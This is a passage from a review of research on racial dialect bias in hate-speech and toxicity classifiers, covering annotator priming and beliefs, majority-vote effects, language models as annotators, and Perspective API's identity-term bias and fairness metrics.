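Kim and colleagues examined whether the penalty also depends on gender. They studied the annotators' labels in the Founta collection, which a classifier would learn from, and did not test a classifier's predictions. They fitted a logistic regression with terms for dialect, gender and their interaction. The results held in a second version that also controlled for political party, in case annotators were reacting to politics.

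Gender made little difference to how often annotators labelled tweets "abusive", but they labelled tweets "hateful" far more often when the language resembled that of African American men than when it resembled that of the other groups. Tweets that resembled African American women's language received the "hateful" label only slightly more often than those that resembled white women's. The estimated increase of up to 77 per cent would raise the rate of "hateful" labels from the collection's average of 5 per cent to about 9 per cent.

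The regression did not control for profanity or subject matter. If the tweets in the male AAE group contained "n\*gga" more often, for example, that alone could produce much of the result. Kim and colleagues call their evidence suggestive and recommend an experiment that varies the language directly.

*Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes* (Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze, 2022) similarly found that annotators had disproportionately labelled AAE tweets, masculine tweets and tweets that were both as hateful or offensive. Classifiers based on BERT, a language model that takes a word's context into account, reproduced the bias when trained on these labels. Balancing the training data made the classifiers fairer by gender but not by race.

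### How much of the gap is profanity?

If AAE tweets contained more threats and insults, a higher flag rate would be partly correct. If they instead contain more harmless uses of words such as "ass" and "n\*gga", the flags are errors, and the classifier penalises the dialect for its vocabulary. A comparison that holds profanity constant removes both differences. It can show whether the classifier penalises AAE for anything beyond swear words, but finding no such penalty would not rule out bias.

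Sap and colleagues tested individual words by removing every tweet that contained a given word, and the correlation between AAE and harmful labels in the training data mostly remained. In the Founta collection, removing tweets with "ass" or "bitch" only slightly lowered the correlation between AAE and the "abusive" label. Removing tweets with "fucking" raised it more than removing any other word did, because that word strongly predicts the "abusive" label but is not typical of AAE. Profanity in other kinds of English had therefore made the correlation look weaker. Because the test removed only one word at a time, it can't rule out that many swear words together explain the correlation.

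Davidson and colleagues instead held a word constant by comparing only tweets that contained "n\*gga" and then only tweets that contained "b\*tch". The last two columns of the table show that most gaps shrank and a few reversed. The 2017 classifier labelled 57.8 per cent of AAE tweets with "n\*gga" as hate speech, against 64.5 per cent of white-aligned ones. A lower rate for AAE tweets is desirable if white users say the word with more hostility. One gap grew, with the Founta classifier labelling 7.4 per cent of AAE tweets with "b\*tch" as hateful, against 2.7 per cent of white-aligned ones.

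Davidson and colleagues conclude that the disparities tend to persist. But for the classifiers trained on the 2017 and Founta collections, the remaining differences are in which harmful label a tweet receives. Both classifiers put about 99 per cent or more of the tweets with either word into some harmful class, whatever the dialect. A platform that removed everything in those classes would treat tweets containing either word almost identically in the two dialects.

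The two words still can't account for most of the overall gap. The 2017 classifier put 22.2 per cent of all AAE tweets and 8.4 per cent of all white-aligned ones in a harmful class, a gap of 13.8 points. One word occurs in 2.25 per cent of AAE tweets and the other in 1.7 per cent. Even if no tweet contained both words and the classifier flagged every tweet with either, they would account for 3.95 points of the AAE rate. They would also account for at least 0.5 points of the white-aligned rate, because "b\*tch" occurs in 0.5 per cent of those tweets. The two words therefore account for at most about 3.5 of the 13.8 points. Other words must produce the rest, and some of those may also be profanity.

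The Founta classifier also labelled AAE tweets as spam 1.85 times as often as white-aligned ones, although spam labels in its training data were more common on tweets with low AAE scores. Swearing does not easily explain this difference. The rates were low, at 2.8 and 1.5 per cent, but they suggest that some classifiers handle unfamiliar dialect badly in general.

Davidson and colleagues say they cannot rule out a real difference in how much abuse the two sets of tweets contain. They also point to a circularity, because the dialect model may rely on some of the same words that the classifiers treat as signs of abuse. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) grouped the words of the Founta tweets into topics. Two topics were particularly common in abusive tweets, and one of them was strongly associated with AAE. The link between AAE and the "abusive"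 label thus seems concentrated in certain content. A topic model can't determine whether that content was abusive or whether annotators misread it.

### Grammar and word choice

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tested the role of swear words more directly in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice*. They trained BERT classifiers on the 2017 and Founta collections and ran them on 50,000 tweets with an AAE score of at least 0.9. They then replaced the swear words in about 6,000 tweets with milder words of similar meaning and ran the classifiers again.

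| Share of AAE tweets labelled | All 50,000 | With swear words | After rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive (2017 classifier) | 28.5% | 96.2% | 64.1% |
| Hate speech (2017 classifier) | 0.9% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Abusive (Founta classifier) | 19.9% | 67.8% | 51.0% |
| Hateful (Founta classifier) | 5.4% | 27.9% | 5.5% |

Rewording had a large effect, especially on the Founta classifier's "hateful" label. But the 2017 classifier still put 66 per cent of the reworded tweets in a harmful class, more than twice its rate for AAE tweets in general. Changing "ass" to "butt" moved one tweet from "offensive" to "normal", but "Brittany dry butt" was still labelled "offensive".

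Some of the remaining flags probably come from imperfect rewording. The researchers checked 50 tweets by hand and found that the program had removed all the swear words and kept the meaning in 78 per cent of them. Other tweets may have been rude even without the swearing. Bose, Pandey and Fund repeated this part of the study in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice* and broadly confirmed that swear words affect the labels, but the size of the effect depended on how they replaced the words.

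Harris and colleagues also looked for an effect of grammar. They listed words and phrases typical of four categories of AAE grammar, such as "finna" (about to), habitual "be", "ain't" and double negatives, and counted how often the classifiers flagged tweets containing them. The 2017 classifier labelled 25 to 29 per cent of the tweets in each category offensive, compared with 28.5 per cent of all the AAE tweets. The Founta classifier labelled 20 to 22 per cent of the tweets in each category "abusive", compared with 19.9 per cent overall. Harris and colleagues concluded that these four categories had little influence.

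Neither half of the study can measure a gap between dialects, because every tweet was AAE. Removing swear words from white-aligned tweets would presumably lower their flag rate too, and the experiment doesn't show whether their rate or the AAE rate would fall further. The grammar test compares AAE tweets that contain a listed phrase with AAE tweets in general, many of which will have other features of the dialect. Some of the listed phrases, such as "gonna" and "wanna", are also common in other kinds of English. In this test, the phrases added no penalty to tweets already high in AAE vocabulary, but a harmless standard English sentence rewritten in AAE grammar could still score higher than the original.

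Resende (2024), in *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*, extended the comparison to six toxicity and sentiment tools, using two sets of spoken interviews as well as data from Twitter and YouTube. After controlling for parts of speech, word categories and similarity of meaning, the study still found bias against AAE expressions in most of the tools. This makes it less plausible that profanity fully explains the bias, although statistical controls remove only the differences they measure.

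Better data would resolve more of these questions than better controls would. Davidson and colleagues call for tweets with reliable labels for both race and abuse. Harris and colleagues want text from Black people who use AAE, with reliable hate speech labels. With such data, researchers could calculate false positive rates for harmless AAE without assuming that the dialects are equally toxic, and could separately count harmless tweets that contain profanity.

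### Newer toxicity models and language models

Later tests have included classifiers trained on data other than the Twitter collections. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a public BERT classifier trained on comments from a competition run by Jigsaw. It gave 10,000 AAE tweets an average toxicity score of 0.279 and 10,000 standard English tweets an average of 0.148. The relative gap was largest for "identity hate", with averages of 0.046 and 0.005, and small for "threat", with averages of 0.008 and 0.006. This pattern would fit a classifier that reacts to reclaimed slurs.

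Ghimire also reports that AAE had the higher false positive rate at almost every threshold. This calculation treats all 20,000 tweets as harmless, so it actually compares flag rates. It doesn't control for profanity and uses the same dialect model as the 2019 studies. It therefore repeats their finding on a model with different training data but doesn't address the objection about swear words. The model's documentation already recommends a successor, which Ghimire did not test.

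Matched texts deal with that objection better, because both versions have the same content. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, used a program to convert statements that people had rated for toxicity into ten English dialects. They asked three small language models, Aya-23, Phi-3 Mini and a version of Mistral NeMo, to rate the results. On average, accuracy in a dialect differed from accuracy in standard English by only 2 to 4 percentage points. But accuracy doesn't show whether a model's ratings are too high or too low, so a model could flag more harmless statements in a dialect, miss fewer harmful ones, and keep the same accuracy. Accuracy was also low, with the models matching the human ratings less than half the time across all the languages tested.

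In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) measured which way dialect shifts language models' toxicity judgments. The study tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-3-mini, Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large. Törnberg wrote 20 short messages in standard English and made an African American English (AAE) version of each by applying nine features of the dialect, nearly all of them grammatical, such as habitual "be", double negatives and dropping "is" or "are". The models had to say yes or no to whether each message was toxic, without being told its dialect.

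Eighteen of the 19 models answered yes more often for the AAE versions. The average difference was 9.1 percentage points. All 19 also rated the AAE versions angry more often, by an average of 15.3 points. Extra profanity can't explain these differences, because the two versions said the same thing. The results also show that grammar can affect a language model's answers, although Harris and colleagues found no effect of grammar in their BERT classifiers.

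The messages expressed confrontation or frustration, and some may have been toxic in both dialects, so the 9.1-point gap is not a false positive rate. The gap could be smaller for friendly or neutral messages. Törnberg's test also gave every model the same 20 pairs, so the models may agree only because of an oddity in how those pairs were written. The question was only whether a message was toxic, whereas a moderation system may give the model a detailed policy.

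Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B refused requests on sensitive subjects less often when the instruction was in AAE than in standard English. AAE therefore does not make language models stricter at every task.

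## Who labels the data, and what they take to be offensive

The annotators of the 2017 and Founta collections judged tweets without being told who had written them or in what dialect. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that giving annotators this information changed their labels. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites this result as evidence that part of the dialect penalty comes from annotation rather than from the tweets. It adds that a shortage of data can't be the whole explanation, because AAE is a variety of English, the language with the most training data.

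### Telling annotators the dialect

Sap and colleagues drew 1,351 tweets from the two collections, covering each dialect and each class of label. Each tweet received five ratings from each of three separate groups of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork site. The 110 workers in the control group saw only the text. Another 143 saw the text and the tweet's likely dialect, as estimated by Blodgett and colleagues' model. The remaining 81 saw the text and the author's likely race, which the researchers inferred from the dialect. About 75 per cent of the workers were white.

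Each worker said whether the tweet seemed offensive to them and whether it could seem offensive to anyone. The table gives the answers for AAE tweets. The mean counts "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1.

| Question | What workers were told | No | Maybe | Yes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone? | Nothing | 32.3% | 25.1% | 42.5% | 0.55 |
| | Dialect | 44.1% | 22.7% | 33.1% | 0.44 |
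| | Race | 41.4% | 28.4% | 30.1% | 0.44 |
| Offensive to you? | Nothing | 60.6% | 12.5% | 26.9% | 0.33 |
| | Dialect | 64.0% | 12.8% | 23.2% | 0.30 |
| | Race | 67.0% | 15.0% | 18.0% | 0.25 |

Naming either the dialect or the race lowered the mean rating for "offensive to anyone" by a fifth. Only naming the race made a statistically significant difference to the rating for "offensive to you".

In the control group, asking annotators whether a tweet could offend anyone, rather than whether it offended them, raised the mean rating by 0.22, twice the effect of naming the dialect. A team that asks the first question will therefore collect many more "offensive" labels than one that asks the second.

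The simplest explanation for the priming effect is that it corrected ignorance. A worker who doesn't know that "his ass" can mean "him" has a reason to reconsider after learning that the tweet is in AAE. Primed workers also read that "n\*gga" and the suffix "-ass" are considered harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. One worked example gave "not toxic" as the answer for "I got my black ass handed to me during this basketball game". The experiment therefore shows that a short briefing changes labels, but not that naming the dialect alone would change them.

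Sap and colleagues raise the possibility that priming also made workers wary of seeming prejudiced. A white worker who reads that the author is probably Black may hesitate to answer "yes", whatever the tweet says. That would explain why only the mention of race reduced personal offence. A sincere change of mind would also explain it, since workers learn from the race label who is probably using a word such as "n\*gga".

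Ratings of abusive tweets could distinguish between these explanations. Knowledge of AAE should lower the ratings of harmless tweets but not those of real threats and insults, whereas a wish to seem unprejudiced should lower both. Sap and colleagues report only one average for all the AAE tweets, and they had no independent judgement of which tweets were harmful. Some of the fall from 0.55 to 0.44 may therefore have come from primed workers excusing abuse. If so, priming reduces over-flagging but also leaves the people those tweets insult less protected.

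### Annotators' beliefs

Annotators also bring their own views to the task. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts were anti-Black, such as "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". Five were in AAE, and five contained swear words but no AAE or anti-Black content. The participants then answered questions about their politics and seven attitudes. One scale measured racist beliefs, meaning denial of racial inequality or resentment towards racial minorities.

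Participants who scored high on the scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as much less racist (r = −0.57) and the AAE posts as slightly more racist (r = 0.09). Racist beliefs account for about a third of the variation (r²) in ratings of the anti-Black posts, but less than 1 per cent for the AAE posts. No attitude significantly predicted how offensive participants found the AAE posts.

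In this experiment, racist beliefs explain the failure to flag anti-Black abuse far better than they explain the over-flagging of AAE. If many annotators held such beliefs, they would label much of the anti-Black abuse in the training data as harmless, but they would rate harmless AAE without swear words only a little more harshly than other annotators would.

The five AAE posts may have been too mild to reveal more. In a second experiment, 173 participants rated 571 posts, many with swear words or slurs. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. Conservatives rated the AAE posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. The gap in racism ratings was more than twice as large for posts containing "n\*gga", with a coefficient of 0.47 against 0.21 for all the AAE posts. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues suggest that some annotators treat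 any mention of race as racist. Dislike of swearing may also contribute, since in the first experiment conservatives and people with traditional values rated ordinary swear words as more offensive.

The researchers had expected white participants to find AAE more offensive than Black participants did, but neither experiment showed a reliable difference. In the first, the two groups' average ratings differed by a nonsignificant 0.14 standard deviations. Only about 83 of the 641 participants were Black, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Being Black is also not the same as knowing AAE, and the team advises recruiting people who speak or understand the dialect.

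### Activists and members of the targeted groups

Some researchers have instead chosen annotators for their expertise. Waseem's 2016 collection used feminist and anti-racism activists alongside crowdworkers. According to the summary in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers were more likely than activists to mislabel content as racist or sexist, though "mislabel" assumes that the activists were right. The activists' knowledge of racism evidently did not prevent bias against AAE. The classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained on this collection applied the "sexism" label to AAE tweets about twice as often as to white-aligned ones.

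Goyal and colleagues at Google and Jigsaw tested whether annotators' identity could serve as a kind of expertise. They recruited three pools of American annotators: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither. Annotators judged whether each comment was toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion. They also judged whether it was an insult, a threat, profanity or an attack on someone's identity.

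The pools differed little on average. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.99 times those of the African American pool, not a significant difference, and 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool. Compared with the African American pool, the control pool had slightly higher odds of seeing an insult (1.07 times) and slightly lower odds of seeing an identity attack (0.94 times). The largest gap was for threats, which the control pool had 0.71 times the African American pool's odds of seeing. If the African American pool noticed real threats that others missed, a classifier trained on its labels would protect people better.

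Similar averages can hide disagreement about particular comments. On 12.4 per cent of comments, the average toxicity ratings of the African American and control pools of raters differed by at least one point on a four-point scale. Each pool gave the higher rating about equally often. Identity came up in 71 per cent of the comments with large differences, compared with about 50 per cent of those with none.

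Chance must account for some of the 12.4 per cent, because any two groups of five people will differ widely on some comments. Recruitment may also have hidden some differences, because all three pools learned the same definition of toxicity. Candidates had to pass a 50-question test, with explanations of their mistakes, and the recruiters took those with the highest scores. The study does not directly test knowledge of AAE, because the researchers chose comments for their subject, not their dialect.

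### Annotators from other countries

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, measured how much disagreement exceeds chance. Their dataset, CREHate, contains 1,580 posts in English. They took 980 from an existing, mostly North American collection and found the other 600 by searching Reddit and YouTube for words that people in Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa had associated with hatred of local groups. Five annotators from each of those countries and five from the United States judged every post, and the majority in each country decided that country's label for the post.

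The labels from all five countries matched on only 56.2 per cent of the posts. Australia and Britain agreed most often, on 83.7 per cent, while Singapore and South Africa agreed least, on 74.0 per cent. The researchers then drew two random groups of five from the 25 judgements on each post, regardless of nationality, and compared the groups' majority labels, repeating this 100,000 times. The average agreement between countries, 78.8 per cent, was 2.58 standard deviations below the average for random groups, so the national differences were unlikely to be due to chance alone.

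Two posts show how local knowledge can affect labels. One used "abbos", a slur for Aboriginal Australians. Annotators in Australia, Britain and South Africa labelled it hate, but annotators in Singapore and the United States did not. A team that hired only Americans would have trained its classifier to treat the post as harmless. The other post called Malays "holier than thou". Australian and British annotators labelled it hate, but Singaporeans did not. The Singaporeans may have understood the remark better, or been more tolerant of a local prejudice. Malays are a minority in Singapore, so most of the Singaporean annotators were probably not Malay.

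The team chose the 600 new posts so that between 40 and 48 per cent of those from each country were hateful according to a preliminary check. Unanimity would presumably be more common in a random sample. The team also had to recruit annotators through different sites: Prolific in Australia, Britain and South Africa, Mechanical Turk in the United States, and Tictag in Singapore. Some of the apparent differences between countries could therefore be differences between the sites' workers.

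### How a majority vote magnifies a misreading

The countries' labels, like those in most datasets, are majority votes. Voting removes occasional mistakes, but it can make a common mistake more common still. Suppose that annotators who know a dialect call a certain harmless tweet offensive 10 per cent of the time, and that everyone else does so 70 per cent of the time. If a tenth of the annotators know the dialect, the chance that a randomly chosen one calls the tweet offensive is

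p = 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.64

With three independent votes, the chance of a majority for "offensive" is

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.70

The table repeats the calculation for other pools and for five votes.

| Annotators who know the dialect | One vote | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 64% | 70% | 75% |
| 1 in 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 40% | 35% | 32% |

Hiring more annotators, a common remedy for unreliable labels, works here only if more than a third of them know the dialect. Otherwise each extra pair of votes makes the wrong label more likely. In the first pool, 63 per cent of the "offensive" verdicts by three annotators would be split votes, but the final label would not show the split.

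Priming keeps the same pool but changes how annotators who don't know the dialect vote. If a briefing lowered the rate at which they called the tweet offensive by a fifth, from 70 to 56 per cent, a majority of three annotators from the first pool would call it offensive about 52 per cent of the time, down from 70 per cent without the briefing. In a pool where half the annotators know the dialect, a majority would call it offensive 35 per cent of the time, even without a briefing.

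### Disagreement as noise or as information

The usual argument for taking a majority vote among annotators is that their disagreement is noise. On this view, a written definition determines the right label, and annotators depart from it because they are careless or have misunderstood it. The remedies are clearer instructions, screening tests and more votes. A platform does have to decide whether to leave a post up, and it is supposed to apply its own rules, not the annotators' tastes.

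Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues argue that combining annotators' votes into one label is inadequate for toxicity, because annotators' identities and beliefs shape what they perceive. The national differences in CREHate support this argument, since careless labeling would not make Australians agree with Britons more than Singaporeans agree with South Africans. Sap and colleagues recommend that dataset builders report annotators' attitudes and demographics, and that classifiers model the variation in annotators' votes.

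Disagreement among annotators can be informative, but some answers are better than others. An annotator who takes "his ass" for an insult has misread the sentence, and a developer has little reason to preserve that reading as a point of view. The low racism ratings that some participants gave to anti-Black posts reflect those participants' own views more than the content of the posts. A classifier trained with full weight on their judgements would protect Black users less. Keeping annotators' separate votes makes more sense when they understand a post in the same way but still differ over whether it is offensive.

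A simple way to keep the annotators' votes is to train a classifier on the share who chose each label. In the invented example, the tweet would get an average target of 0.64 instead of the label "offensive". This target reflects the dissent, but the people who know the dialect are still badly outnumbered, so a classifier that learned it would still flag the tweet at a threshold of 0.5.

In 2022, Davani and colleagues proposed a model in which one shared network processes the text and a separate output for each annotator predicts that person's vote. Developers can still take the majority of the predictions, but they can also see how much the predictions differ. A platform could then send the posts with the most disagreement to a human moderator. The model needs enough labels from each annotator to learn that person's habits, which is difficult when thousands of crowdworkers each label only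 a few posts.

Jury Learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in the same year, lets developers choose whose predicted votes count. The model predicts how a particular annotator would judge a post, using the text and what it has learned about that annotator, including personal characteristics. The developers then specify the make-up of a jury and use its predicted verdict. Suppose, in the invented example, that they require two jurors who know the dialect and one who doesn't. The chance of a majority for "offensive" is then

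2 × (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7) + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7 ≈ 0.14

This is a fifth of the 70 per cent for three annotators picked at random from the first pool. To get this result, developers would need to know which annotators know the dialect, and have enough of them to predict their votes accurately. They would also have to decide who belongs on the jury, whereas in a majority vote the voters are whoever signed up for the work.

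Race and gender would be poor substitutes for that record, because they predict individual judgements weakly. In the first experiment by Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, Black participants rated the anti-Black posts 0.30 standard deviations more offensive than white participants did. If the ratings in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white one only about 58 per cent of the time. For AAE posts, there was no reliable difference. Goyal and colleagues also found nearly identical toxicity odds in their African American and control pools.

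*Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024) uses 219,359 judgements from five datasets to examine how closely language models match annotators' views of offensiveness. Demographic variables accounted for only a fraction of the mismatch, and the analysis also considered other factors, such as how difficult a text was to judge. A jury with seats reserved by race might therefore look representative but predict people's judgements badly. An annotator's past votes, or a short test of the dialect, would probably be a better guide than race.

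### Language models as annotators

Developers increasingly use language models to label training data because human annotation is slow and expensive. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) used language models including GPT-4 and Llama-3 to label seven hate speech datasets, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers put AAE tweets into classes such as "hate", "offensive" and "abuse" more often than tweets in standard English, and had a higher false positive rate on the AAE tweets. A language model can therefore pass on a bias against AAE to the small, fast classifiers that platforms run on most posts.

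Okpala and Cheng also tried dialect priming by adding the dialect to the models' prompts. The models then put AAE tweets in the harmful classes even more often, the opposite of the effect that Sap and colleagues had found in people.

One possible reason is that language models associate the dialect with unfavourable stereotypes. In Törnberg's matched texts, all 19 models rated the AAE versions less professional, by an average of 77 percentage points, and the writers less educated, by 69 points. Naming the dialect in a prompt may trigger these associations even for tweets with few AAE features. People may hold similar stereotypes, but the workers in the 2019 experiment also read that certain words were harmless, and they may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. A useful experiment would give a language model the dialect's name in one prompt and a full explanation of its vocabulary in another.

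Tests that only state a speaker's identity, or signal it with a name, may miss a penalty against dialect. *Who Speaks Matters* (2025) found that dialect features in a text changed models' hate speech labels more often than explicit statements of the speaker's identity did. Törnberg found a similar contrast in judgements of employability. All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3 points, but rated writers of AAE as less hireable, by an average of 31 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the kind of bias that is easiest to audit.

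Larger models changed their labels less often in *Who Speaks Matters*, so the problem may diminish as models improve. Combining the votes of several current models is a less promising remedy, because nearly all of Törnberg's models were biased in the same direction on toxicity, and voting can't correct an error that the models share.

Models differ greatly in how readily they label text harmful. *Two Wrongs, No Right*, an audit of three small open models, found that Zephyr labelled 72.9 per cent of offensive texts as benign and flagged only 3.1 per cent of inoffensive ones. Mistral's false positive rate for hate speech was 60.4 per cent. A developer who compared only false positives would prefer Zephyr, and bias against dialect would be hard to see in a model that flags so little. A classifier trained on such a model's labels would also learn to miss most offensive language, including abuse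 of speakers of African American English.

Another idea is to have a model label posts as if it were a member of a particular group. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, found that models with such personas were biased, but in significantly different ways from human annotators. Lee and colleagues had already found that language models matched the CREHate labels from Australia, Britain and the United States more closely than those from Singapore and South Africa. The models also had limited success when asked to judge posts as people in a particular country would. Personas therefore cannot yet reliably replace annotators who know the dialect or the country.

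Language models may be more reliable for comparing classifiers than for labelling individual posts. *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (2025) found that the models' labels often differed from people's on particular posts but ranked classifiers in a similar order. That could save a developer much of the cost of human testing. But a ranking would not show a bias against dialect that all the classifiers share.

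## Perspective API and speech about identity

A classifier can also penalise people for what they talk about, whatever dialect they use. Early versions of Perspective API, Jigsaw's public tool for scoring toxicity, gave a high score to the harmless sentence "I am a gay man". Jigsaw's researchers traced the error to the training data and published a fix, so its cause is better understood than that of the dialect penalty.

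Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 as a free tool. According to the news site OODA Loop, The New York Times announced that June that the tool would let it open most articles to comments, and by 2021 Jigsaw was processing about 500 million requests a day. Researchers came to depend on it too. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 tested Perspective itself, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training data for those models. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service.

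### What the score was meant to estimate

Jigsaw built Perspective to keep people talking. Vasserman's slides, *Conversation—AI*, describe the problem as abuse that makes people give up on conversations, so that the loudest voices remain. Jigsaw therefore defined a toxic comment as one rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion.

This definition doesn't mention groups, so a crude insult about someone's cooking can be toxic, while a politely worded claim that one race is inferior might score low. Perspective also returns separate scores for threats, insults, profanity, severe toxicity and attacks on identity. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw defined each in only one sentence and never explained how these scores relate to the main one. They also question whether toxicity drives people away at all, citing an experiment in which removing toxic posts from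 social media feeds reduced the time people spent there.

The labels came from crowdworkers. According to Jigsaw's *Research*, a summary of the company's datasets and papers, about 4,000 annotators first marked personal attacks in 100,000 Wikipedia comments, with ten judgements per comment. Later, 5,000 crowdworkers rated the toxicity of about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Jigsaw then added nearly two million comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. Raters labelled these "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" or "not toxic".

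Perspective's public definition required a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions let raters apply the label for either reason alone. Raters could therefore label rude banter between friends as toxic even if nobody would leave because of it. Jigsaw did not document who the raters were.

Perspective turns what it learned from these labels into a score between 0 and 1. The score doesn't measure how severe a comment is, and it isn't the chance that a comment on a real website is toxic, because Jigsaw normalised it against a collection in which half the comments were toxic. Suppose that a score of 0.8 correctly means odds of 4 to 1 in that collection. On a website where 8 per cent of comments are toxic, the odds would be

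4 × (0.08 ÷ 0.92) ≈ 0.35

which is a probability of about 26 per cent. Roughly three out of four comments with that score would be harmless.

### Why "gay" raised the score

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues examined a neural network that Jigsaw had trained on 127,820 Wikipedia comments. They listed common identity terms (words that name a social group) and compared each term's frequency in toxic comments with its frequency in all comments.

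| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 6.0 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5.0 |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 4.0 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 2.5 |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2.0 |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 1.2 |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.9 |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3 |

In a test sample from the same source, 9.6 per cent of comments were toxic. If the training comments were similar, about 58 per cent of those containing "gay" were toxic (six times 9.6). The rest were harmless, and a network can in principle learn to use context to tell the two kinds apart. This one had too little data to do so, and treated the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

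Only one in 200 ordinary test comments contains "gay", too few to show the problem clearly, so Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates and put 50 identity terms into each. The templates included "I am a [term] person, ask me anything", which is harmless whatever the term, and "I hate all [term]", which is toxic. This gave them 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, with labels determined by the templates. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) used the same idea to measure how much a prediction changes when only the identity term does. It gives the example of toxicity classifiers that call "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic.

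Dixon and colleagues added harmless text containing the affected terms until examples with each term were no more likely to be toxic than the average comment. They took the text from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be harmless, and found that 99.5 per cent of the 1,000 examples they checked were. They also matched the added text to the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short. They added 4,620 examples in total. By the published frequencies, about 640 comments in the original data contained "gay", and some 370 of those were toxic. Lowering that share to the average of 9.6 per cent would have required about 3,830 comments containing the word, or about 3,200 more.

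To summarise how unequally a model treats the terms, the researchers used the false positive equality difference:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the false positive rate on all harmless template sentences, and FPRₜ is the rate on those containing term t. If the overall rate is 20 per cent and three terms have rates of 10, 10 and 40 per cent, the absolute differences sum to 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. A lower sum means more equal treatment of the terms. The false negative equality difference is the same sum for false negative rates.

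Dixon and colleagues trained each version of the model ten times. As a control, they trained a version with 4,620 random examples from Wikipedia articles to check whether any improvement came simply from having more data.

| Version of the model | AUC, ordinary comments | AUC, template sentences | Equality difference, false positives | Equality difference, misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.1 | 36.7 |
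| Random text added | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.7 | 36.9 |
| Repaired | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.9 | 30.7 |

The repair cut the false positive equality difference by 29 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments. Using random text instead did not help. The total before the repair was 74, which is too large for a sum of fifty differences of at most 1, so the totals presumably cover all ten training runs. If so, a term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by an average of about 15 percentage points before the repair and 11 points after it.

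The sum measures only inequality, so a model that flagged every harmless sentence would get a perfect score of zero. It is reassuring that the false negative figure fell, since a repair that uses only harmless text could have made the model miss more abuse. But the toxic templates are blatant, and a model that catches "I hate all [term]" may still miss subtler abuse.

Wikipedia articles would be little help in repairing a dialect penalty, because they are in formal English and contain very little AAE.

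### Three ways to compare scores

The equality difference depends on a threshold, and Perspective's users choose their own. An ordinary AUC needs no threshold, but it can hide bias when computed separately for each group. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) solves this by computing three AUCs for each group. Two of them compare comments that mention the group with the rest of the data, called the background.

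| Measure | Harmless comments | Harmful comments | Example of an error that lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Mention the group | Mention the group | "I am a gay man" scores above "I hate all gay people" |
| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC | Mention the group | Background | "I am a gay man" scores above "I hate all Canadians" |
| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC | Background | Mention the group | "I hate all gay people" scores below "I am a Canadian" |

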